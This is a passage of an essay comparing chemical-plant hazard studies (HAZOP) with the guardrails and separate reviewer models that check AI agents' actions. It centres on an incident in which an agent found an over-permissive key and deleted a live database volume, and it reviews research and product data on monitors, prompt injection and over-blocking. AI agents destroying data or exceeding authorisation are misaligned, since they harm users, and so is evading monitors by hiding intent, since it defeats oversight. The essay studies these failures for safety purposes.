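2. Find a key for the cloud provider.
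3. Back up the volume.
4. Delete the volume.

For a procedure, Rausand has the team apply the guide words to each step's intention and to the conditions around it. Lihou, in *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time*, adapts the words to sequences. "Early", for example, means starting a step before its cue, the condition that should be met first. "Repeat" covers doing a step twice, such as adding the same quantity of a chemical again. Lihou also wants the team to work from a flowchart that shows the cues between operations. The agent's plan has no cues, so a team would probably ask for one before step 4, such as "when someone has restored a file from the backup".

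The worksheet below uses the facts of the PocketOS case. Nobody reviewed the real deletion, so the reviewer here is an imaginary engineer at the company.

| Step | Deviation | Fact that exposes the hazard | Did the planner have it? | Would the reviewer have had it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a volume | Other than: the volume holds live data, which step 4 will destroy | Which environments use the volume | No, but it could have checked | Perhaps, and could have checked |
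| 2. Find a key | More: the key gives access to live systems as well as test ones | What the key permits | Apparently not | No, the company thought it was only for web addresses |
| 3. Back up the volume | No: there is no copy outside the volume | Where the provider keeps backups | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| 4. Delete the volume | Too early: the data disappears before anyone can cancel | The provider's website delays deletions by 48 hours, but its API doesn't | Apparently not | Probably not |
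| 4. Delete the volume | Out of sequence: the agent deletes the volume before the backup is finished | Whether a complete, working backup exists | Only if it waited and tested one | Only by testing one |

Writing the questions from the guide words is almost mechanical, and a language model could do it in seconds. The answers to the questions in the first four rows were in Railway's records and documentation. Handing the decision to a reviewer who knew no more about Railway than the agent did would not have supplied those answers.

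The second row is the most worrying because the reviewer would have held a false belief rather than just lacked information. Crane says PocketOS had no idea the key could delete anything. An engineer there might have listed the key as a safeguard, reasoning that a key for web addresses can't do much damage.

Engineers can deal with this by bringing in whoever has the missing knowledge. Rausand's list of extra people to invite to a HAZOP includes a supplier's representative. Lihou describes a study of an offshore platform in which the process designer couldn't attend, so the team wrote down its assumptions about what the automatic switches did and checked them with the designer before each meeting. A reviewer of an agent's plan could similarly write down an assumption such as "this key can only change web addresses" and then query the provider's system for the key's permissions.

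Even the supplier may not fully know how its own system behaves. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee explained that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour delay applied only to the website (Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026)). The employee was right about the delay, but Railway later restored PocketOS's data after the same kind of deletion. Railway's chief executive first replied to Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

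In Rausand's flowchart of a HAZOP, the team can answer the question "Any hazards?" with yes, no or not sure, and if it isn't sure, it looks for more information. A reviewer that can only accept or refuse a plan has to guess when it isn't sure.

More capable models can still make this kind of mistake. In July 2026, Antipov reported in the Russian news story *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the newer Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

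### What the knowledge costs engineers

Rausand says a HAZOP team should have the plant's drawings, data sheets, layout and operating instructions, as well as its start-up and emergency shutdown procedures. The basic team for a process plant has a leader, a secretary and five others, who cover the project, commissioning, the process, instruments and safety.

DOE's *Table 4.17 Time Estimates for Using the HAZOP Study Method* (2004), from a US Department of Energy handbook, gives these figures for how long a study takes:

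| | Preparation | Meetings | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or simple system | 8–12 hours | 1–3 days | 2–6 days |
| Large or complex process | 2–4 days | 1–4 weeks | 2–6 weeks |

The estimates date from 1992, but the department reaffirmed the handbook, *Chemical Process Hazards Analysis* (2004), in 2022. If all seven people attend every meeting, the meetings for a large process take 35 to 140 person-days. Writing up the results can take longer than the meetings, but it mostly involves the leader and the secretary.

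*Rules of Thumb for HAZOP Study Time Estimation*, an industry blog post from The Petro Solutions, suggests reviewing two or three nodes a day for a continuous process, or two to three hours per node with about six hours of meetings a day. For procedures, it suggests one or two steps a day. At that rate, the agent's four-step plan would need two to four days of meetings, or 84 to 168 hours of work for a team of seven. This estimate is probably far too high, because steps in a chemical procedure are usually more complicated than choosing and deleting a volume. But even a hundredth of that time would be an hour or two of people's work to review something an agent can do in seconds.

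Assessing some consequences takes calculations that the team can't do in a meeting. Lihou rates severity from 0 to 4, and a hazard with severity *S* should happen less than once in 10^*S* years. In the offshore version, one death is a 3 and several deaths are a 4, so an accident that could kill several people should happen less than once in 10,000 years. For anything above 2, Lihou expects separate calculations of how far the consequences would reach and how reliable the protection is. These calculations can be very uncertain, as the seven teams that studied the ammonia plant found.

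Lihou's rule is useful partly because reviewers need hard-to-get knowledge mainly for the worst outcomes. Reviewers of AI plans could use a similar rule, with a quick check for most actions and a thorough one for any that delete data, spend money or affect a live system. A simple program, rather than the planner, should decide which check applies.

Engineers can also spread the cost of a study over the life of a plant, which may be decades, whereas an agent may use a plan only once. But many of the facts in the worksheet, such as where the backups are, would apply to thousands of plans, so finding and recording them once could take much less work than finding them again for each one.

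### Guardrails that predict outcomes

Language models can review plans far more cheaply than a team of engineers, and several groups have built guardrails that predict the effects of an agent's action before the agent takes it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well these guardrails work.

In the strictest version, the agent proposes an action. A world model, in this case another call to a language model, receives the action, the history so far and the safety rules. It predicts what will follow, whether the result will be risky and which rules it will break, and gives its reasons. A gate then admits the action or returns it to the agent. The agent can revise the action until it runs out of attempts, and each revision goes through the same check. For example, the gate might return a report that contains people's private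 details, and would then check the redacted version before the agent could publish it.

Zhao and colleagues compared this with giving the agent no predictions, and with letting it ask for a prediction whenever it liked. They used four models as agents on two sets of tasks, one involving digital work and the other simulated household chores. These are the results without predictions and with the gate:

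| Agent | Safety score, digital work | Completion score, digital work | Household tasks confirmed as done safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The results for digital work are more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. The gate raised the safety score of all four agents, although two of them completed noticeably less. It clearly helped only Gemini in the household tasks.

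The smaller differences in the household tasks may be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for predictions in those tasks when it had the option, yet its rate of safe completion was 5.5 percentage points lower than when it didn't have the option.

Optional predictions generally helped little. In digital work, they lowered the safety scores of two agents and raised those of the other two by less than three points. Agents usually changed their action after asking for a prediction, but Zhao and colleagues counted an improvement in safety at most 20% of the time.

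The gate also required much more computing, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Average use per task rose from about 135,000 tokens to 850,000 in digital work, or 6.3 times as many, and from 45,000 to 141,000 in household tasks, about 3.2 times as many.

Some invented figures show when the gate would be worthwhile. If a million tokens cost $1, the gate adds about 72 cents to a digital task. Suppose one task in 10,000 would otherwise cause $50,000 of damage, and the gate prevents half of these accidents. It then saves an average of $2.50 per task, well over the cost of the tokens. But if a finished task is worth $50 and the gate prevents one in 20 from being finished, the lost work also costs $2.50 per task. Unnecessary refusals could therefore cost more than the tokens.

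### How good the predictions are

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, by giving seven models recordings of agents at work and asking which later actions would be risky. Many models were fairly accurate overall but missed a lot of the risky actions. This is possible because most actions are harmless. If only five actions in 100 are risky, a model that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time but misses every risky action. Developers who choose a reviewer by its accuracy could therefore end up with one that rarely catches risky actions.

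Predictions were generally less reliable further ahead. Several models missed many more risks after the first step, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed. Predicting further ahead was harder partly because the model had to predict the agent's next actions as well as their effects. A reviewer with a complete written plan would at least know the intended steps, which is an advantage of reviewing plans instead of single actions.

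With Qwen as the agent, Zhao and colleagues replaced the content of the predictions with irrelevant text. Surprisingly, the safety score rose by 3.5 points, while the completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions completely, the safety score rose to 90.1 but the completion score fell to 13.7, presumably because the gate stopped a lot of harmless work and left the agent few chances to break rules.

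A higher safety score is poor evidence that a reviewer understands consequences, because some of the improvement may come just from interrupting the agent. Testers could check for this by repeating the test with meaningless predictions in place of the reviewer's.

Accurate predictions didn't solve the problem either. In another test, the researchers ran each proposed action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and gave the agent feedback based on the observed result instead of a predicted one. Qwen scored 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for completion, compared with 85.1 and 82.4 with ordinary predictions. A harmless action can still lead to a violation later if the agent doesn't consider its result when choosing the next steps.

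A sandbox also contains only what its builders put in. A copy of PocketOS's test environment would have helped only if it had reproduced the connection between the volume and the live database. Otherwise, the deletion would have looked harmless.

The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that a world model's predictions can make an agent less careful. In one case, the model predicted no risk, and the agent went ahead without checking anything else.

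### SafePred and DreamGuard

Zhao and colleagues took their prediction method from SafePred, an earlier 2026 guardrail that uses a language model to predict an action's consequences and compare them with written safety policies. SafePred can then make the agent replace the action or rethink the task. A person can read its predictions and dispute them. But a language model has to process a history that grows with every step, which often takes several seconds, according to *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

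DreamGuard, which Lin and colleagues published in August 2026, takes an average of 25 milliseconds per check. A small neural network summarises everything that has happened so far in a fixed-length list of numbers. Rather than describing the future in words, the network predicts how the proposed action would change this list and calculates two scores from the result. One estimates whether the action itself would cause harm, and the other whether the whole sequence seems to be heading towards harm.

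The second score is meant for cases where each step looks routine. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace, and later creates a public link that exposes it.

They trained the network in two stages. It first learned from recordings of agents to predict a compressed version of what the agent would see next. They then trained it on recordings in which the harmful steps were labelled. For the second score, a harmful step has a target of 1, and a step *k* steps before it has a target of:

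exp(−(*k* − 1) / *ρ*)

Here *ρ* controls how fast the warning fades with distance from the harm. If *ρ* is 2, the targets for the three steps before the harm, starting with the nearest, are 1, 0.61 and 0.37. Steps earlier than a set limit have a target of zero.

When the guardrail is running, it averages the second score in two ways, one that gives some weight to the whole past and one that covers only recent steps. It then combines these averages with the first score. Leaving out some adjustable weights, the formula is:

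1 − (1 − immediate risk) × (1 − long-running risk) × (1 − recent risk)

Scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 combine to about 0.75, so several moderate warnings can add up to a strong one. DreamGuard blocks an action if the immediate risk is above one threshold, and puts it on hold if the combined risk is above another. The hold is a useful equivalent of "not sure" in a HAZOP.

In tests with long sequences that ended in harm, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action 96.3% of the time. A guardrail that stopped everything would score 100% on this measure, so the score means little without the rate of false alarms. A separate test with running agents better shows the balance between safety and usefulness. The safety rate was 72.9%, and the agents kept 90.4% of their usefulness. Lin and colleagues call this the best trade-off among the guardrails they tested.

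DreamGuard might have put PocketOS's deletion on hold, because searching for a key and then deleting something probably resembles what happened before other accidents. But recognising a suspicious pattern takes much less knowledge than predicting a consequence. DreamGuard could not have detected that the volume held live data unless the agent had already seen evidence of it. Somebody would still have had to check before deciding whether to allow the deletion.

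This suggests using the two kinds of guardrail together. A fast, learned score could screen every action, and a slower reviewer could investigate the ones it flags and holds. This would take much less computation than running a full prediction every time, but the slower reviewer would never see the risks that the score missed.

### Three places to keep the knowledge

Developers can keep knowledge of the world in the planner, in the reviewer, or in an explicit model that both of them use. Each has different costs:

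| Where the knowledge is | To build | To update | To run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner | General knowledge comes with the model, but local facts need instructions or more training | Retrain the model or rewrite its instructions | Little, apart from the time it takes to look things up |
| The reviewer | Nothing extra for an existing language model; labelled recordings for a system like DreamGuard | Retrain or re-instruct it separately from the planner | Three to six times the tokens in Zhao and colleagues' tests, or 25 milliseconds a check for DreamGuard |
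| An explicit model | Somebody has to record the systems, permissions and backups | Somebody has to correct it after every change | Probably little, if it only involves looking up facts |

A capable planner already has much of the general knowledge. In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof applies to idealised environments that the agent can observe completely, but it suggests that developers can't save much by building a highly capable planner that leaves all prediction to a reviewer.

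Facts are also easiest to use during planning, because the planner can avoid a bad plan instead of waiting for somebody to refuse it. But the planner has to look up the relevant facts. Crane says that Railway's documentation explained what happens to backups, and that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. More knowledge would have helped only if the agent had used it.

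A reviewer has no task to finish, which can give it an advantage over the agent even if it knows no more. In Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, the world model was the same language model as the agent, so the gate mostly added a second look and the power to refuse. With Qwen as the agent, results were similar when a different language model made the predictions. The gate raised Qwen's safety score but lowered its completion score, and optional predictions made Qwen less safe.

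The main reason to have an explicit model of the world is that neither AI model could have determined what PocketOS's key permitted without checking. Guaranteed safe AI depends on such a world model, and a HAZOP team uses engineering drawings for a similar purpose. A record of local facts can be much simpler than either. Railway provides written "agent skills" that explain what a service and an environment are on its platform and what to check before making a change. Abdelwahab describes these as giving the agent a model of the platform so that it doesn't have to guess. A reviewer could read them too, and users of the coding tool Claude Code can already give its reviewer extra context about their own systems.

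It makes sense for the provider to write such a record, because it has the facts and thousands of customers can use the result. Each customer would still have to add its own details, such as which volumes hold live data.

Keeping the record up to date may take more work than writing it. Within days of the accident, Railway changed its API so that deletions wait 48 hours, as they already did on its website. Even a careful record of the old behaviour was then wrong. This mistake would be fairly harmless, since it would make a reviewer too cautious. But if a delay were removed, a reviewer still relying on it could approve a deletion that nobody could undo.

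A planner and a reviewer who rely on the same record will also share its mistakes. If the record wrongly lists a key as able to change only web addresses, both will believe it. The reviewer should test the most important facts against the real system, for example by restoring a file from the backup before allowing a deletion. This takes a few minutes, which is too long for every action but reasonable for the few that could destroy a business.

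Developers can also change the system so that a reviewer needs to know less. With a 48-hour delay on deletions, it matters less whether the reviewer knows exactly what is on a volume, because people can cancel the deletion if something breaks. A key that works only in the test environment makes the first row of the worksheet much less dangerous, since the agent can't use it to delete a live volume. These measures resemble Kletz's inherently safer designs. But nobody can recall a payment or a confidential email by waiting, and a delay helps only if someone notices the problem in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so if the delay had applied to the API that Friday, PocketOS could probably have recovered its data before the rental firms' customers arrived on Saturday morning.

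## What separate reviewers of AI agents have caught and missed

Several AI companies now have a separate model check an agent's actions before they happen. Google described a checker for its Chrome browser in December 2025, and by the end of April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had released similar ones for their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. These checkers work on people's real tasks, unlike most of the guardrails that researchers have tested.

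Separate reviewers of AI agents mostly replace a human reviewer. Claude Code used to ask its user before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention, which the company calls approval fatigue. Users could also turn the requests off, which left nobody checking the agent's actions. Anthropic's log of agents that went too far includes one that misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a codebase.

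### What each reviewer sees

The three designs give their reviewers very different amounts of information:

| Reviewer | What it receives | What its designers leave out | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | The user's messages, the agent's commands, the project's standing instructions | The agent's explanations and the results of its commands | Most commands and network use, but not reading files or most edits inside the project |
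| OpenAI's Auto-review | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant commands and their results | The agent's hidden reasoning | Only actions that go beyond preset limits |
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | Metadata about the proposed action | Unfiltered content from web pages | Each action the agent proposes |

Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model as a classifier to allow or block each action. The first stage gives an immediate answer and leans towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it before deciding. A blocked agent is told the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, which limits how much an agent can gain by persisting.

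Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and the network connections it can make. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond those limits, and that it can look up missing facts but rarely does. It weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely impact. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustration based on OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative to four of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

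Chrome's critic checks whether an action serves the user's stated goal, and it can veto the action and send the planner the reason. In Parker (2025), *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Google's security team accepts that the critic has less context than the planner but says it also has "a simpler job". The post gives no catch rates.

### Shielding a reviewer and informing it

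Designers withhold information from a reviewer for two reasons. The agent might talk the reviewer into approving something, for example by claiming that the user had already implicitly agreed. A web page or file might also contain hostile instructions aimed at any AI that reads it (prompt injection). *Designing for Doubt* (2026) goes further than any of the three products by proposing a guard that reads only the user's message and checks only whether the user has confirmed this particular action.

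Anthropic tried giving its classifier the agent's explanations and the results of its commands, and the classifier did worse on overeager actions. With the commands alone, it missed the fewest overeager actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic settled on giving it the commands and the user's messages. This avoids one of the problems with the 737 MAX, because the reviewer sees the agent's actual commands rather than the agent's description of them.

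But some commands are hard to judge without context. A command to cancel job 4127, for example, doesn't show whose job it is. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a checker on nine models to measure the effect of context. Even when they stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, and for which project, the checker approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations when given only the commands, compared with 4% when also given the results of earlier commands.

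The surrounding software can solve part of this problem by looking up facts itself. Before running a command that would discard unsaved changes, Claude Code now checks whether there are any and tells the classifier. Neither the agent nor a web page writes that answer, so it is unlikely to manipulate the classifier. Anthropic added more context about the environment after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. The miss rate on such attacks then fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

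A reviewer that reads more can still be useful. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from another company, prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex 19.03% of the time without a reviewer and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence for auto mode's classifier because only 0.09% succeeded without it.

### How many overeager actions they caught

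To test auto mode before launch, Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%, and the sample leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. The second stage's reasoning therefore removed nearly all the false alarms but also let more overeager actions through.

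OpenAI's Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions, but these were synthetic. Auto mode did better on synthetic cases than on real ones, missing 5.7% of invented data leaks, so the two companies' figures don't show which reviewer is better. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of real requests from OpenAI's staff, so its false alarm rate on those requests was about 1% or less, depending on how many of the refused requests were actually harmful.

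Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't reliable against a model that hides its intentions, because the model's requests may look harmless.

### Auto mode and people judging the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its subscribers and published a study that compared it with human reviewers. An unnamed research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

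The setting was artificial. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and they knew someone was evaluating them, though not what the study was about. Anthropic was also comparing its own product with the alternative. A clearly dangerous command mainly tests whether the reviewer notices danger, whereas many of the actions in the launch test were reasonable ways of doing what the user wanted. The 89% therefore doesn't mean that auto mode had improved since that test.

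Fatigue probably explains part of the testers' poor result. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The published counts also show that a second, human check would have added little. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those, or 5%. Their overall catch rate was 13.6%, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

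People did much better in a smaller experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6% of those seven. It may have helped that they made only 18 decisions and that the requests described each action in plain language.

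In another group, a model first decided which actions to refer to the participant. It referred all seven overreaching ones, but participants blocked them only 53.9% of the time. A good reviewer therefore provides limited protection if it refers actions to someone who usually says yes. Some of the approvals may have reflected what participants wanted, though. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants were happy to allow.

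Anthropic also has data from real work. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and a language model graded the harm.

For many users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks turned off.

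### Whole plans and single commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This is probably the most interesting figure for the comparison with engineering, because a HAZOP also covers a whole design.

One explanation is that a plan gives people more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and displays of proposed file changes give users the most information. Most approval requests show only a single line of code. A request to run a setup script, for example, may show the script's name but not what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files or causing similar problems, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had let actions through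 automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. Some cases involved both.

The two rejection rates don't show that people find more hazards in plans, because a user may also reject a plan that is slow or misses the point, and asking for a better one takes little effort. Most single commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Developers should also be wary of treating past approvals as a record of what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may come from tiredness and pressure to deliver.

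A plan lets people object before the agent carries it out. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can explore a project and write a plan, but it normally can't edit the code until the user approves. The user can then have auto mode check the individual steps, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Using both checks is closer to engineering practice than using either alone, since people judge the overall design and a faster reviewer looks for problems during the work.

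### Mistakes about what the user authorised

When Anthropic examined auto mode's misses at launch, it found that in most of them the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes to a codebase), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. The current rules require a user to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as which branch the agent may overwrite.

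Anthropic warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that risky actions could get through when the user's intent was ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for jobs such as deleting old files and restarting services. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that auto mode's classifier never saw file edits inside the project, which made up more than a third of all actions. Among the actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70.3% of those that went too far, and it blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

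Yang and colleagues used the same requests in November 2026 to test the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, another coding agent. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the forbidden actions, and blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones. Yang and colleagues found that the main cause was missing rules: 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only that user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the checker about this limit.

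It is debatable whether approving such an action is the checker's mistake. A HAZOP team would have the same difficulty with a pipe whose design intent nobody had written down, because it couldn't tell what counted as a deviation. However, the team would ask what the intent was, which a checker that can only allow or block actions can't do.

Yang and colleagues next added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

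| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The planners benefited even more. When they repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action. Qu and colleagues had seen a similar effect in Claude Code. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that agents respond to stated limits but don't infer them from the task. But Yang and colleagues took the limits they stated from the answer key, so these were complete and correct. Real users would have to think of the limits themselves, as Leveson's designers have to think of constraints.

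Some mistakes remained even with clear limits. In one run, Codex's checker rated 76 of 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. In those 16 cases, it correctly rated the authorisation as poor but gave more weight to its estimate of harm.

Using a stronger model didn't reliably help. Misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. For Claude Code, they fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. False alarms in a separate set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

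In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that failed reviews can easily be mistaken for successful ones. They tested guardrails on the same operation with and without valid permission, such as a refund before and after a manager withdrew the authority to make it. A reviewer that always approved or always refused would therefore get half the cases wrong. When asked for a detailed, structured review, one model gave no usable decision in at least 117 of 160 cases. The system blocked the action in all of these cases, so its count of prevented actions looked good even though the model had often failed to give a usable decision.

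When given a written policy and evidence of who had permission, two of the eight reviewer set-ups judged all 160 cases correctly. One of these two wrongly approved only one of a further 1,215 requests based on public examples of access rules. When Jing and colleagues required a second reviewer to agree as well, this eliminated the wrong approval but also 171 correct ones.

These results suggest that today's models can apply clear permissions fairly reliably, and that the harder problem is finding out what the permissions are. What a user has permitted isn't always clear to people either. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a model judge and a human disagreed in a few cases about whether an agent had gone too far, and the model could read the user's permission more broadly than the human did.

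### How these checks differ from a hazard study

The deployed reviewers judge one action at a time, usually within seconds, and mostly look for kinds of harm already listed. Auto mode's documentation lists dozens, including mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to a live system. This kind of review is more like a checklist than a HAZOP, whose guide words are meant to help a team find problems nobody has thought of.

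Checking actions against a list of known dangers can work well. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested fast models that return probabilities without writing text, using 2,643 synthetic actions and rules such as "permanently deletes data". Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised one model's catch rate from 89.3% to 98.2% and cut the share of harmless actions it interrupted from 30.6% to 4.8%. It typically returned a result in 0.12 seconds. Beno works for a company that sells this kind of checker, and language models wrote and labelled the test cases, so the results may be worse in real use.

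A reviewer that judges each action separately can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that arranges meetings. It offers one time if a busy calendar slot holds an ordinary meeting, and a different time if the slot holds a confidential interview. The assistant is allowed to make either offer, but someone who noticed the pattern could learn about the interview. The paper analysed six published guardrail designs and concluded that none could detect this leak, because none compares what the agent does in the two situations.

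Checking whether an action is permitted can take less knowledge than predicting its consequences. Auto mode's current rules would probably have blocked the deletion of PocketOS's database, even if the classifier knew nothing about what was on the volume, because the agent hadn't created the volume and the user hadn't named it. When a deletion command doesn't show what it would delete, the rules block it until the agent or the user gives the exact location, which is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty.

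Checking whether the user permitted an action is little help when the user asked for the harmful action, as someone at ICI might have asked for the bigger pump. A list of dangerous actions is also unlikely to include installing a pump too powerful for a vent. OpenAI's reviewer considers an action's likely impact as well as permission, but it approves some risky actions because the user explicitly requested them.
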